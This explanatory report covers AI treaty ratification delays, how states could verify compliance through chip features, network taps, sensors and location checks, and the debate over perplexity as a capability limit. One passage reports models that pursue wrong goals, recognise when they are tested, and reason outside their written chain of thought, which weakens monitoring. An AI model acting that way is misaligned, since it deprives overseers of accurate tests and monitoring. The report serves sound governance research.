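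A treaty can bind a state that applies it only provisionally. Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty in 1994, applied it provisionally and never ratified it. In 2014 an arbitration tribunal held that the treaty had bound Russia anyway, and ordered it to pay about 50 billion dollars to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos. Governments that remember the case may hesitate to apply an AI treaty provisionally, and some constitutions restrict the practice.

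Provisional application also doesn't give a government new powers at home. The countries that provisionally applied the 1947 trade agreement promised to follow many of its rules only as far as their existing legislation allowed. Under an AI treaty, governments that can already require developers to report large training runs could start exchanging those reports soon after signature, but any part that needed new powers would have to wait.

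### The Council of Europe's AI convention

Work on the first binding international treaty on AI began in 2019, and the treaty does not yet bind anyone. It would require its parties to ensure that public authorities, and companies acting for them, use AI in ways consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It would not limit training runs, and it exempts national security.

| Stage | Dates | Length |
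|---|---|---|
| Feasibility work | May 2019 to December 2021 | 2 years 7 months |
| Drafting | January 2022 to March 2024 | 2 years 2 months |
| Adoption (17 May 2024) and opening for signature | March to September 2024 | 6 months |
| From the EU's signature to its ratification | September 2024 to May 2026 | 1 year 8 months |
| Four more ratifications, at least three by member states | Since May 2026 | Still open |
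| Delay after the fifth ratification | Not begun | 3 to 4 months |

A first committee spent the feasibility stage surveying existing rules, consulting outside groups and deciding what sort of treaty to write. It favoured a framework convention, which sets out principles and lets each state choose how to apply them. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Stoyanova, 2025) gives three reasons: detailed duties might be premature, rigid ones might obstruct innovation, and states would be more willing to bind themselves to a looser treaty.

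The EU was still working on its own AI law during the drafting stage, and Commission officials told Hoxtell that they had deliberately slowed the talks until they had a mandate. Serious negotiation began only in the spring of 2023 and took about a year. The resulting text was designed for wide membership. The United States, supported by Britain, Canada and Japan, insisted that each government should choose whether to apply the convention's duties to private companies. Campaign groups objected that companies cause most of the risks. The EU had wanted stricter rules for companies but gave way, partly because its own law would cover them anyway.

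When the convention opened for signature on 5 September 2024, the Council of Europe's Secretary General hoped that ratifications would follow "quickly", Eunews reported. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). On 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* page still listed 21 signatories and only the EU's ratification. An August 2025 update to Werner's (2024) *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* incorrectly states that Britain, France, Norway and others had ratified and that the convention would enter into force that November. The Dutch list shows no ratification by Britain or Norway, and France has not even signed separately.

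France is missing because the EU signed on behalf of its 27 member states, none of which has signed for itself. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five but not towards the three that must come from members. If the EU countries continue to leave the convention to the EU, those three must come from the other 19 members, 15 of which have signed. The threshold is still low, since Andorra, Iceland, Liechtenstein and San Marino, with well under a million inhabitants between them, could bring the convention into force on their own. Even if they all ratified before the end of 2026, it would not bind anyone until April 2027, because the text adds a delay of at least three months.

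The lawyer Mujib Jimoh, whose analysis the Hungarian business site Portfolio reports, thinks so few governments have ratified because signing already gives them most of what they want. They can say that they support the first binding AI treaty without changing anything at home. Ratification takes parliamentary time, and entry into force would set up a conference of the parties to interpret the convention and monitor how governments carry it out. The American government has also changed since the negotiations. The Biden administration negotiated a scope that matched its own executive order on AI, and Hoxtell notes that the Trump administration later rescinded that order.

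Another Council of Europe project suggests that much of the delay comes from governments not making ratification a priority. On 15 May 2026, the day the EU ratified the AI convention, the Council decided to establish a special tribunal for Russia's aggression against Ukraine. Fakti.bg's *Ukraine calls for swift ratifications of tribunal against Russia* reports that nine countries had completed their domestic procedures for joining it by late November. They included Britain, Iceland and Norway, which signed the AI convention on the day it opened for signature but have not ratified it. The comparison is not exact, because paying for a tribunal probably requires less new law than regulating AI. But those three governments can evidently complete an international commitment quickly when they care about it.

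The delay also keeps other countries out, because states that took no part in drafting the convention can join only once it is in force. Its negotiators kept the text loose to attract the rest of the world, most of which cannot join yet.

### How long ratification usually takes

Bilateral treaties show the domestic part of the delay most clearly, because only two states have to ratify. Haftel and Thompson collected 2,595 bilateral investment treaties signed between 1959 and 2007. These treaties protect companies from one country that invest in the other. They used event history analysis, which estimates how likely an event is at each point in time, given that it has not happened yet. Unlike a simple average, this method can include treaties that are not yet in force.

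Both sides had ratified about half of bilateral investment treaties within two years of signature. At the end of 2007, almost a quarter, about 600, were still not in force, according to the summary in UNCTAD's *The Politics of Investment Treaty Ratification*. Higher legislative hurdles and other checks on the executive slowed ratification. Countries with predictable political systems ratified faster, probably because their leaders could foresee obstacles and avoided signing treaties they could not get ratified. Japan had ratified all 15 of its treaties, while Brazil had signed 14 in the 1990s and ratified none.

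Treaties with many members take longer. Korula studied 61 environmental treaties that states adopted and brought into force between 1972 and 1992. For the 31 European parties she covered, counting the European Community as one, a treaty entered into force an average of 4.2 years after its adoption. Treaties on the atmosphere, which had strong public attention, took 2.5 years, and those on rivers and seas took 5.2. She had expected the communist countries to be faster, since their parliaments approved whatever the government wanted, but found no significant difference from the West. So parliaments cannot account for all of the delay, and Korula suspects that rival interests inside the communist bureaucracies took up as much time. She left out treaties that had not entered into force by 1992, such as the UN's Law of the Sea Convention, then ten years old, which biases her average downward.

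Mazzega found a similar figure in more recent data, a median of 4.4 years from adoption to entry into force across 51 environmental treaties from 1958 to 2018. The median gap between signing and ratifying was 2.7 years, again leaving out states that never ratified. Ratification times varied widely by treaty. Among states that ratified, the median time from adoption to ratification was 328 days for the Paris climate agreement and about 13 years for a 1997 convention on shared rivers.

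The largest of the environmental studies, *A Comparison of International and Domestic Sources of Global Governance Dynamics* (Koubi, Bernauer and colleagues, 2010), covers 180 countries and 255 environmental treaties that opened for ratification between 1950 and 2000, and it includes countries that never ratified. It counts any binding commitment as ratification and estimates, for each year, the chance that a country which had not yet ratified a treaty would do so. An appendix puts this chance at 1.8 percent in the year the treaty opens and 2.3 percent in each of the next two years, after which it gradually falls. The average treaty had 3 ratifications after one year, 12 after three and only 30 by the end of the period. Countries were more likely to ratify when others in their region already had, so a slow start can cause further delay.

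### Is one ratification unusually few?

These rates give a rough standard for the AI convention. The Council of Europe's 46 member states and eleven other states took part in the drafting, according to Data Phoenix's report *The Council of Europe opened a first ever international legally binding AI treaty*, so 57 states could ratify. The chance that a given state has not ratified after the opening year and the two following years is 0.982 × 0.977 × 0.977, or about 93.7 percent. Multiplying the other 6.3 percent by 57 gives about 3.6 expected ratifications, compared with the one the convention has.

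The calculation assumes that a human rights treaty on AI is ratified at the same rate as an environmental treaty of the last century, that all 57 states are equally likely to ratify, and that they decide independently. It also counts 2024 and 2026 as full years, though the convention was open for less than four months of 2024 and 2026 is not over.

The number of states matters more than any of these. If the 27 EU countries leave ratification to the EU, there are 31 candidates, made up of 30 states and the EU itself. The expected number of ratifications then falls to about 1.9, and the chance of seeing no more than one is roughly 40 percent, compared with 12 percent for 57 candidates. But countries that helped to write a treaty should be keener on it than the average country in a worldwide sample, so 1.9 is probably too low. The convention looks somewhat slow, but not abnormally so. If its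 first signatories take the median time that Mazzega found, they will ratify around May 2027.

Averages like these are a poor guide for a treaty on training runs, because it would need the United States and China in particular to ratify it. By 2000 the United States had ratified 74 of the 255 environmental treaties and China had ratified 50, while France and Germany had each ratified 132.

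## What must be invented before states can check each other's AI?

Even if the United States and China ratified a treaty on large training runs, each would still need a way to tell whether the other was obeying it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this job in two. A checker has to establish that a country's declared uses of compute are what the country says they are and follow the rules, and that the country has no large undeclared uses.

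For a declared training run, the checker must confirm that the model came from that run, and then that the model, its data and its code meet the rule's requirements, such as passing the safety test. To rule out undeclared runs, it must account for all the work done in the data centres it knows about and make sure there are no others, because even perfect records from those centres would not reveal a run in a hidden one.

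Baker and colleagues consider only work that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months, which leaves out most universities and small firms. They also point out that much of the checking is the same whatever the rule, because a checker always has to know which models, data and code a country used before it can test them. This overlap lowers the risk that engineers who start early will build the wrong thing.

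Finding hidden data centres requires fewer new inventions than the other parts of verification. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has located data centres holding about 15 percent of the world's leading AI chips, though it used public sources and looked only for large sites. Tracking chips is more promising than searching for buildings. If inspectors followed every new chip from the factory to a known data centre, they would have to search only for chips already in circulation when the treaty took effect.

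### Six ways of checking

Baker and colleagues describe six methods, which they call layers because governments could use several at once. A full version of any one layer could in principle verify compliance alone, so the others would be backups in case it failed. Three of the layers rely on hardware and three on people.

Chips can provide evidence of how they are used. Secure boot, a feature of many modern chips, lets a chip start only with approved software. Confidential computing protects data while a chip is processing it, so that even the machine's owner cannot read it, and can also show an outsider which code is running. With better versions of these features, a chip could log its work for confidential analysis. This would give a closer view than any other layer. But each government would have to trust the companies that designed and made the chips, which is difficult between rivals,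 and owners of older, less secure chips might have to replace them.

Network taps avoid some of this problem because they are separate devices. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange data. A tap records this traffic, and software checks it against the declared work. Engineers from both sides could examine the tap before it was installed, and some versions would work with existing chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) contains a schematic design for such a device. The device would help confirm declared work and account for known data centres, but it could not find hidden ones.

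Analog sensors measure physical quantities such as the power a data centre draws. They reveal little about what the chips are computing, so inspectors would also have trusted computers re-run a sample of the declared work and compare the results. For example, a data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 720-hour month. The operator declares jobs that used 7 million, and the re-runs confirm that those jobs were real and needed that much computing. The sensors confirm that the chips did no more work than these jobs and the declared idle time allow, give or take 0.2 million chip-hours. If the smallest forbidden training run takes 2 million, it cannot have happened at this site that month. The margin has to be small because unexplained hours add up across sites and months, and twenty such data centres would have 4 million between them in a single month.

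The other three layers are much older ideas. A whistleblower programme gives employees a safe and confidential way to report violations, perhaps with a reward. Inspectors can interview engineers and managers and look for inconsistencies between their accounts. National intelligence agencies can recruit informants, intercept communications and break into computer systems, all without the other country's consent. Nobody knows how well any of these would work. Whistleblowing and interviews depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Intelligence findings are hard for third countries to confirm.

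### What works now and what is missing

The three layers that rely on people could provide some assurance with little preparation. Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors could also start counting chips and installing cameras almost at once if governments let them in. They wrote the paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of more powerful AI.

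Counting chips shows where they are but not what they are computing. Inspectors who cannot tell what a data centre is doing can still ask its operator to switch it off and check that it stays off, which Koopmanschap and Barten treat as the reliable last resort. So states could verify a crude agreement today, such as a halt to all work at certain sites, but not yet one that banned a few dangerous training runs and allowed all other work. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, warned in August 2026 that without better verification technology, "pacing" AI development could become a euphemism for pausing it.

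Baker and colleagues list the main research tasks for the hardware layers:

| Layer | State of the technology | Main unsolved tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Chip security features | Early versions are already in leading chips, but may not withstand a determined state | Confirm which code, model and data a chip used; check a finished chip against its published design; get openly vetted security designs into leading chips |
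| Network taps | Designs and a first pilot | Work out from the traffic whether a group of chips ran only the declared job; design and make suitable taps; build small clusters that both sides can guard |
| Analog sensors | Research and early experiments | Predict how much power a declared job should use; recognise declared jobs that someone has designed to mislead a re-run; make sensors and tamper-proof enclosures for servers |

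They give no such list for the personnel layers, partly because their own research was unclassified.

Making the devices is probably the easier half of the problem. A tap can record every message between chips and still leave inspectors unsure what the messages mean. Checking a finished chip against its design is also very hard because, as Harack and colleagues note, the known ways to examine an advanced chip's whole structure destroy it. All of these methods also have to work against a government that is trying to defeat them. Baker and colleagues expect that it will be possible to circumvent the hardware layers until there is substantial progress on the tasks in the table.

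In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought the vast majority of the methods they reviewed would need years of research and development. The most encouraging exception was a secure processor that engineers could add to existing chips to monitor what those chips do. They thought one version could be designed and tested in less than two years. But in August 2026, IFP found that most of the promising technologies had not yet become working prototypes. The estimate may still be right, since it was for how long the work would take once someone started it.

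### Which agreements could states verify?

Harack and colleagues assessed whether states could verify six example agreements today, and whether they could after five years of serious effort. They made four pessimistic assumptions so that their conclusions would still hold if technology and politics changed. They assumed that developers will be able to spread a training run across several data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms will rapidly increase what a given amount of compute can do. They also assumed that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that future treaties may have to regulate even that work in detail.

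| Example agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
| Share AI chips | Yes, if the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies in data centres | No | Maybe |
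| Regulate computations in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The agreements that states can already verify resemble older ones on subjects such as civilian nuclear energy. Members of a joint research project, for example, can see how its money and chips are used. The imagined rule on training runs belongs in the fifth row, where five years make the greatest difference. Agreements on weapons remain hard to verify because weapons are mobile and secret, and few armies would let a rival examine the software inside them. So even if the governments discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva agree on binding rules, they will probably struggle to verify compliance.

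Harack and colleagues assumed a period of five years for the comparison, and they don't claim the work would take exactly that long. They say rules on data centres could become verifiable "within a few years". They think engineers could design, build and install devices outside the chip in as little as several months of focused effort, but new features inside the chip would take several years to become widespread.

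### Proving compliance without giving away secrets

To prove that it is complying, a state has to show its rivals things that may make it less secure. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff. The talks on biological weapons ran into this problem over visits to laboratories and factories. With AI, an inspector might learn enough to copy a model, and might also learn military secrets if the same data centre does work for the army.

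Digital evidence is easier to inspect confidentially than a fermenter, because a computer can examine data without showing it to anyone. Harack and colleagues propose that the parties to an agreement jointly build and guard a neutral data centre and inspect all of its hardware. Each country's own data centres would continuously produce cryptographic commitments, which are short strings of characters calculated from the code, data and models in use. A commitment reveals nothing about the material it was calculated from, but if the country later substituted different material, the commitment would no longer match.

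The other governments would keep these strings. When they wanted to check a training run, the country would send the encrypted code and data to the neutral data centre. A computer there would confirm that the material matched the earlier commitments, run the agreed tests on it, and release only the result, such as whether the run stayed below the limit. The other governments could also keep their test questions secret, so that developers could not prepare a model for them.

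The commitments are only useful if the equipment that makes them can be trusted. They could come from confidential computing on the chips or from special hardware in the network. Harack and colleagues suggest using both, so that a weakness in one would be less likely to compromise the whole system. They consider confidential computing the quicker option because some leading chips already have it, but how well it resists very sophisticated attacks is one of their main research questions.

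Much of this has not been built yet. Scher and Thiergart call computing facilities that both sides trust "a tall order", and list them among the things states must start on early. The builders must secure the site against each other as well as outsiders, and agree which country it should be in. They also need a way to show that a secret test measures what its owner claims, rather than extracting information. For military work, Harack and colleagues suggest research on data centres in shipping containers, which inspectors could verify before the army moved them to an undisclosed place.

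A good way to verify AI would change what states are willing to negotiate. Harack and colleagues compare it to the end of the Cold War, when new ways of verifying missiles helped make the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces possible. Baker and colleagues worry more about abuse, because verification equipment could leak secrets, slow innovation or concentrate power in whoever controls it. If a device can enforce rules as well as check compliance, they want several parties to approve any action it takes.

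### What should the rule measure?

States could use all of this equipment to check whether a model was above or below some limit, but it would not help them decide what the limit should measure or where to set it. Baker and colleagues leave that question to separate research. Compute is the usual measure, but it is becoming less reliable. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that most of the Claude models the American developer Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, and many took far fewer. A treaty with its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> would have missed most of that year's new models from one of the world's leading developers.

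On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a different yardstick in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning, it then practises tasks such as writing code and gets rewards for doing them well. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts text it has not seen before, after pretraining, and a lower score is better.

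Researchers usually quote the logarithm of perplexity, which they also call the loss. For a text of N tokens it is

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × [ln p<sub>1</sub> + ln p<sub>2</sub> + … + ln p<sub>N</sub>]

where p<sub>1</sub> is the probability that the model gave to the correct first token, and so on. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would score 0.69. By OpenAI's measurements GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37 to 40 percent. A later model at about 0.76, or 47 percent, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be.

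Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit and not cross it until they can monitor AI behaviour well enough. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, supported the idea a week later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes combining perplexity with other evaluations. Perplexity is attractive because it has tracked progress since the early GPT models, while most benchmarks become too easy within a few years. It also reflects improvements in algorithms, which a limit on compute does not capture.

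Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic published its own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but Kaplan saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. The most important is that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning. IT之家 gives the figures that Kaplan used, with capability scores from an internal Anthropic version of an index that combines many benchmarks:

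| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, similarly argues that perplexity differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from other methods.

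Kaplan's other objections are about how developers would respond. They could easily make the loss figure look worse without weakening the model, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). They would also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that pursue the wrong goals. Anthropic has evidence that faulty training exercises contributed to some recent incidents. Its models with more pretraining also did better on automated tests for such behaviour, although Kaplan cautions that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them.

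Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, used models that anyone can download to estimate how much a perplexity limit would slow progress. Among reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability still rose 52 percent as fast as it did among the best reasoning models overall, with a plausible range from 35 to 75 percent. If the same holds for the leading companies, the limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. But Ivanov doubts that the result would transfer fully, especially once developers had no other way to improve their models. Kaplan's first objection therefore weakens the proposal but doesn't defeat it.

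OpenAI admits several of these problems, including that different developers test on different texts. Its own figures come from tests on its internal code, which outsiders cannot repeat. For a treaty, governments would have to choose a common text, keep it out of every developer's training data, and find a way to compare models that divide text into tokens differently. They would also have to measure the model before reinforcement learning and prove that the finished product came from it. A jointly verified data centre could run such a test, but only after states had agreed on all of this.

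Kaplan would track loss together with a model's abilities after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also suggests outside auditors stationed at AI companies and a delay before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. His proposal would be harder to game, but it would give negotiators more to argue about. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's report, published in March 2026, concludes that AI capabilities are still growing faster than evaluators' ability to test them.

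OpenAI's proposal also needs a second measure, for deciding when monitoring is good enough to go past the limit. Developers now often monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Kaplan concedes that more capable models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Pachocki suggests waiting for a successor to this method, but nobody has specified one yet. The two companies exchanged data and objections within twelve days, which is quick by diplomatic standards, but they have not agreed on a number or even on what it should measure.

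### Who is doing the work?

IFP writes that by some optimistic measures "barely 50 people" worldwide are working on technical AI verification. The hardware firm Amodo dates the field to a paper that researchers from companies, universities and think tanks published shortly before GPT-3 came out in 2020, which would make the field about six years old.

IFP doesn't give a total cost. If fifty people cost an average of 300,000 dollars a year each, staff would cost 15 million dollars a year, but this is only a guess at the order of magnitude. Equipment is a large additional expense. One modern AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack more than 3 million, and an ideal cluster for building prototypes perhaps tens of millions. IFP considers access to such hardware a major bottleneck.

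Some practical work began in 2026. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo describes two projects. Amodo is building a pilot system that combines network taps with re-running declared work, on a rack of Nvidia's H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a start-up, has fitted out servers with the older H100 chips so that a government-funded team can try to defeat the verification methods. That team controls the test plan and publishes failures too, which makes its results more useful than a company's own demonstration. Researchers are also working on sensors. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), for example, is about using the electric current that chips draw to check declared work.

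Pressure for a larger effort is growing. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support international work on the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. IFP responded by proposing a consortium of government, industry and charities that would set up shared test hardware, offer prizes and build a complete verifiable data centre as a pilot. It also wants the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, to fund prototypes, as its predecessor did in the 1960s with Project Vela, which developed ways to detect nuclear tests. These are still proposals, and according to IFP, no organisation is yet responsible for having verification technology ready in time.

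A system designed only by Americans, or only by Chinese, would also do little to reassure the other side. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by American, Chinese and other researchers, discusses how the two countries could develop methods that both trust. It finds that the available methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing. The governments are at an earlier stage. In November 2026 the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides would discuss sharing ways to test advanced AI, and their planned system for warning each other of serious incidents was not yet in operation (VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026)).

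The five-year estimate therefore still looks reasonable, but most of the five years probably lie ahead. Harack and colleagues published it in July 2025, and a serious effort that began then would have taken until the middle of 2030. Fifty people and a few racks of chips are not the serious effort they had in mind. If that effort began in January 2027, it would take until the end of 2031.

The work could also go faster than that. Harack and colleagues thought the devices outside the chip might take only months, and AI can now do much of the programming. But AI will also help those who want to defeat the equipment, and it cannot do much to speed up rival governments as they inspect each other's hardware and decide whether to trust it. A treaty that lets most AI work continue needs advanced methods that do not exist yet. Some people think these methods can wait because intrusive inspections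 would be enough in an emergency, and that may be true for a complete halt.

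## How long does it take to get checking equipment into the world's AI chips?

Once engineers have a working checking method, they still have to get it into the world's leading AI chips, which number about 20 million. How long this takes depends mainly on whether the method needs new hardware. A software update can reach a chip already in use within days of its release, but a new circuit has to be designed, manufactured and delivered before it can check anything.

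### From a specification to a working chip

A new chip feature begins as a specification of what the circuit must do and which attacks it must withstand. Engineers then design the circuit and test it in simulation. Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, announced its Hopper generation in 2022 and Blackwell in 2024, and is now selling the next one, Vera Rubin. Chip makers work on several generations at once and settle the main features of each long before it goes on sale. If governments specified a feature in January 2027, it could easily be too late for Vera Rubin's successor and have to wait for the generation after that.

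The security review is the hardest step to estimate the time for. A company can review its own chip during design. A rival government would also want to confirm that the factory had followed the design, and nobody can yet do this fully without destroying the chip. If reviewers find a flaw late, the chip may have to be manufactured again.

Manufacturing time has a fairly firm minimum, because a chip goes through hundreds of steps in a fixed order. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chip makers' trade body, says it can take up to 26 weeks to make and package a finished chip. Some customers then buy directly from Nvidia, while others buy from server builders such as Dell, or from small resellers supplied by a few big distributors, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026). Installation can be quick if the building and its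 power supply are ready. The AI company xAI says it built its first large data centre in Memphis, with 100,000 chips, in 122 days.

If design takes two years, manufacture half a year, and delivery and installation another half, the first chips with the feature would be working three years after the specification. Two years is optimistic for the design, and the total includes no time for a failed review. Nearly all of that time is spent on the work itself, so greater political will would shorten it only a little.

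### Three ways to equip a chip

Governments could avoid much of this delay by updating the software or firmware (the low-level software that controls the chip itself) on existing chips. They could also fit separate devices beside them.

| Route | Time | Assurance | Chips it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software or firmware update | About one year, for location checks | Good against ordinary smugglers, doubtful against a determined state | Existing chips with suitable security features |
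| Device beside the chip | Under two years to design and test one version, plus production and installation | Potentially high, since both sides can examine the device | Existing and new chips, one server at a time |
| Feature designed into new chips | About three years to first use, then more to spread | Potentially the highest, if both sides trust the designer and the factory | New chips only |

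The one-year figure comes from Avellar and Grunewald, and the estimate for the separate device comes from Scher and Thiergart. An update can be this quick because chip makers have already done the slow part for commercial reasons. Customers wanted to be sure that rented chips were genuine and had not been tampered with, so recent chips contain a secret key that can be used to verify their identity.

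Researchers disagree about how far to trust that key. Scher and Thiergart, writing in 2024, thought that checking locations by signal delay would take two to four years to develop. They were considering a well-resourced government trying to cheat, and doubted that existing chips could protect their keys against it, so new chips or an added security processor might be needed. Avellar and Grunewald, writing in 2026, were considering how to enforce American export rules, where a check is useful even if it only makes smuggling more expensive. A treaty between the United States and China would need a standard closer to Scher and Thiergart's.

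The add-on processor that Scher and Thiergart favour could save snapshots of a chip's memory and control which other chips it communicates with. A protective enclosure could destroy the chip if someone tried to open it. Baker and colleagues say that the strongest network taps need redesigned hardware around the chip, which would bring back part of the delay that retrofitting is supposed to avoid.

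Fitting the devices would be a big job but a feasible one. At eight chips to a server, 20 million chips fill about 2.5 million servers. If a team can equip ten servers a day and works 250 days a year, a thousand teams could finish in a year. Ten a day is a guess, and small sites might be exempt. But the teams would need physical access to other countries' data centres, and getting that agreed would probably be harder than the installation itself.

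### How signal delay reveals a location

Location checking is the checking method closest to widespread use. It shows roughly where a chip is, not what it is computing. A treaty could use it to make sure chips stayed in declared data centres and were not moved to hidden ones.

The check starts when a trusted server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. The landmark confirms the signature and notes how long the reply took. Since no signal travels faster than light, the chip's distance d from the landmark cannot exceed

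d = v × T / 2

where T is the time between sending the number and receiving the reply, and v is the speed of the signal. The formula divides by two because the signal travels both ways. It also counts the time the chip spends signing as travel time, which makes the limit looser but keeps it safe.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so every millisecond of round-trip delay allows for 100 kilometres of distance. If a landmark in Singapore gets a chip's reply after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres of fibre away, or 1,500 kilometres if the signal somehow travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum. Either way, the chip cannot be in Shenzhen, in southern China, which is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore.

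An operator can delay a reply but can't make it travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that whoever holds the key is nearby. A slow reply is inconclusive, because the chip may be far away or the network may be congested. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how several landmarks can narrow down the location. Each landmark gives a circle that must contain the chip, so the chip has to be where the circles overlap. The circles are larger on real networks than in theory because, as *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out, signals may take indirect paths and network equipment often gives test signals low priority.

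Because of these delays, whoever runs the checks has to decide how late a reply may be. *5G CATS* (2026), a paper on locating chips over mobile phone networks, explains that the limit has to be above the slowest reply from a chip that is where it should be, and that every extra millisecond lets a cheat keep the chip another 100 kilometres of fibre away without being detected. A limit that is too strict produces false alarms. If one legitimate reply in a thousand is late, daily checks on 100,000 chips will produce about 100 false alarms a day. Requiring three late replies in a row would almost eliminate them if the delays were independent, but a network fault can delay every reply from a site at once. The paper recommends judging a series of replies, and warns that a lock that disabled a chip after one failure would also disable chips that were where they should be.

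The worst failure would be someone extracting a chip's key, because they could then use an ordinary computer near the landmark to answer for a chip thousands of kilometres away. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) says that better physical protection of the key would make location checks much more trustworthy than they are with existing chips. It also notes that a landmark very close to a chip can locate it precisely. Inspectors could therefore put a landmark inside each declared data centre to learn much more than which country a chip is in.

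Chips also cannot reply while in a crate or a warehouse, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest that anomalies in the signals should trigger a video check or a visit. Visits have weaknesses too. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server builder Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme involved showing inspectors dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers in place of the missing ones, but a dummy without a working chip could not have signed a landmark's message.

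### What Nvidia already offers

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is software that customers install on their servers. It reports the temperature, power use and condition of their chips, and can also show where the chips are. When Nvidia first described the software in 2025, customers could choose whether to use it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* observed that this limited its value against smugglers.

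The software became generally available in May 2026. It works on Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but Nvidia offers attestation only on the two newer generations. Attestation lets a chip prove cryptographically that it is genuine and unaltered. According to Avellar and Grunewald, researchers have built a prototype of delay-based location checking on the H100, a Hopper chip, so the restriction to newer chips may come partly from Nvidia's product rather than from the older hardware.

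On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. It said the software already covered more than 100,000 chips. That is about half a percent of the world's 20 million, and the share should rise as the requirement takes effect. Some sellers have a commercial reason to cooperate. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that a manager at an American server company with a base in Malaysia said it would adopt the tool if that helped its customers get approval to buy chips.

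Nvidia took roughly a year to go from describing an optional tool to requiring it for some customers, which fits the one-year estimate for an update. Nvidia may have spent much of that year waiting. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called mandatory chip tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of a bill to require tracking, says Nvidia's staff privately told him they could do it (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. The company announced its requirement only after a scandal over its chief executive's relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a customer suspected of helping to supply restricted chips to China.

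### The Chip Security Act

Foster's bill, the Chip Security Act, would make the American government require a way to detect whether exported AI chips have ended up in countries such as China. Its sponsors introduced it on 15 May 2025. The original text, the Office of Rep. Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025), also presents tracking as a way to relax export controls, since the government could allow larger shipments to partner countries if it knew where the chips were.

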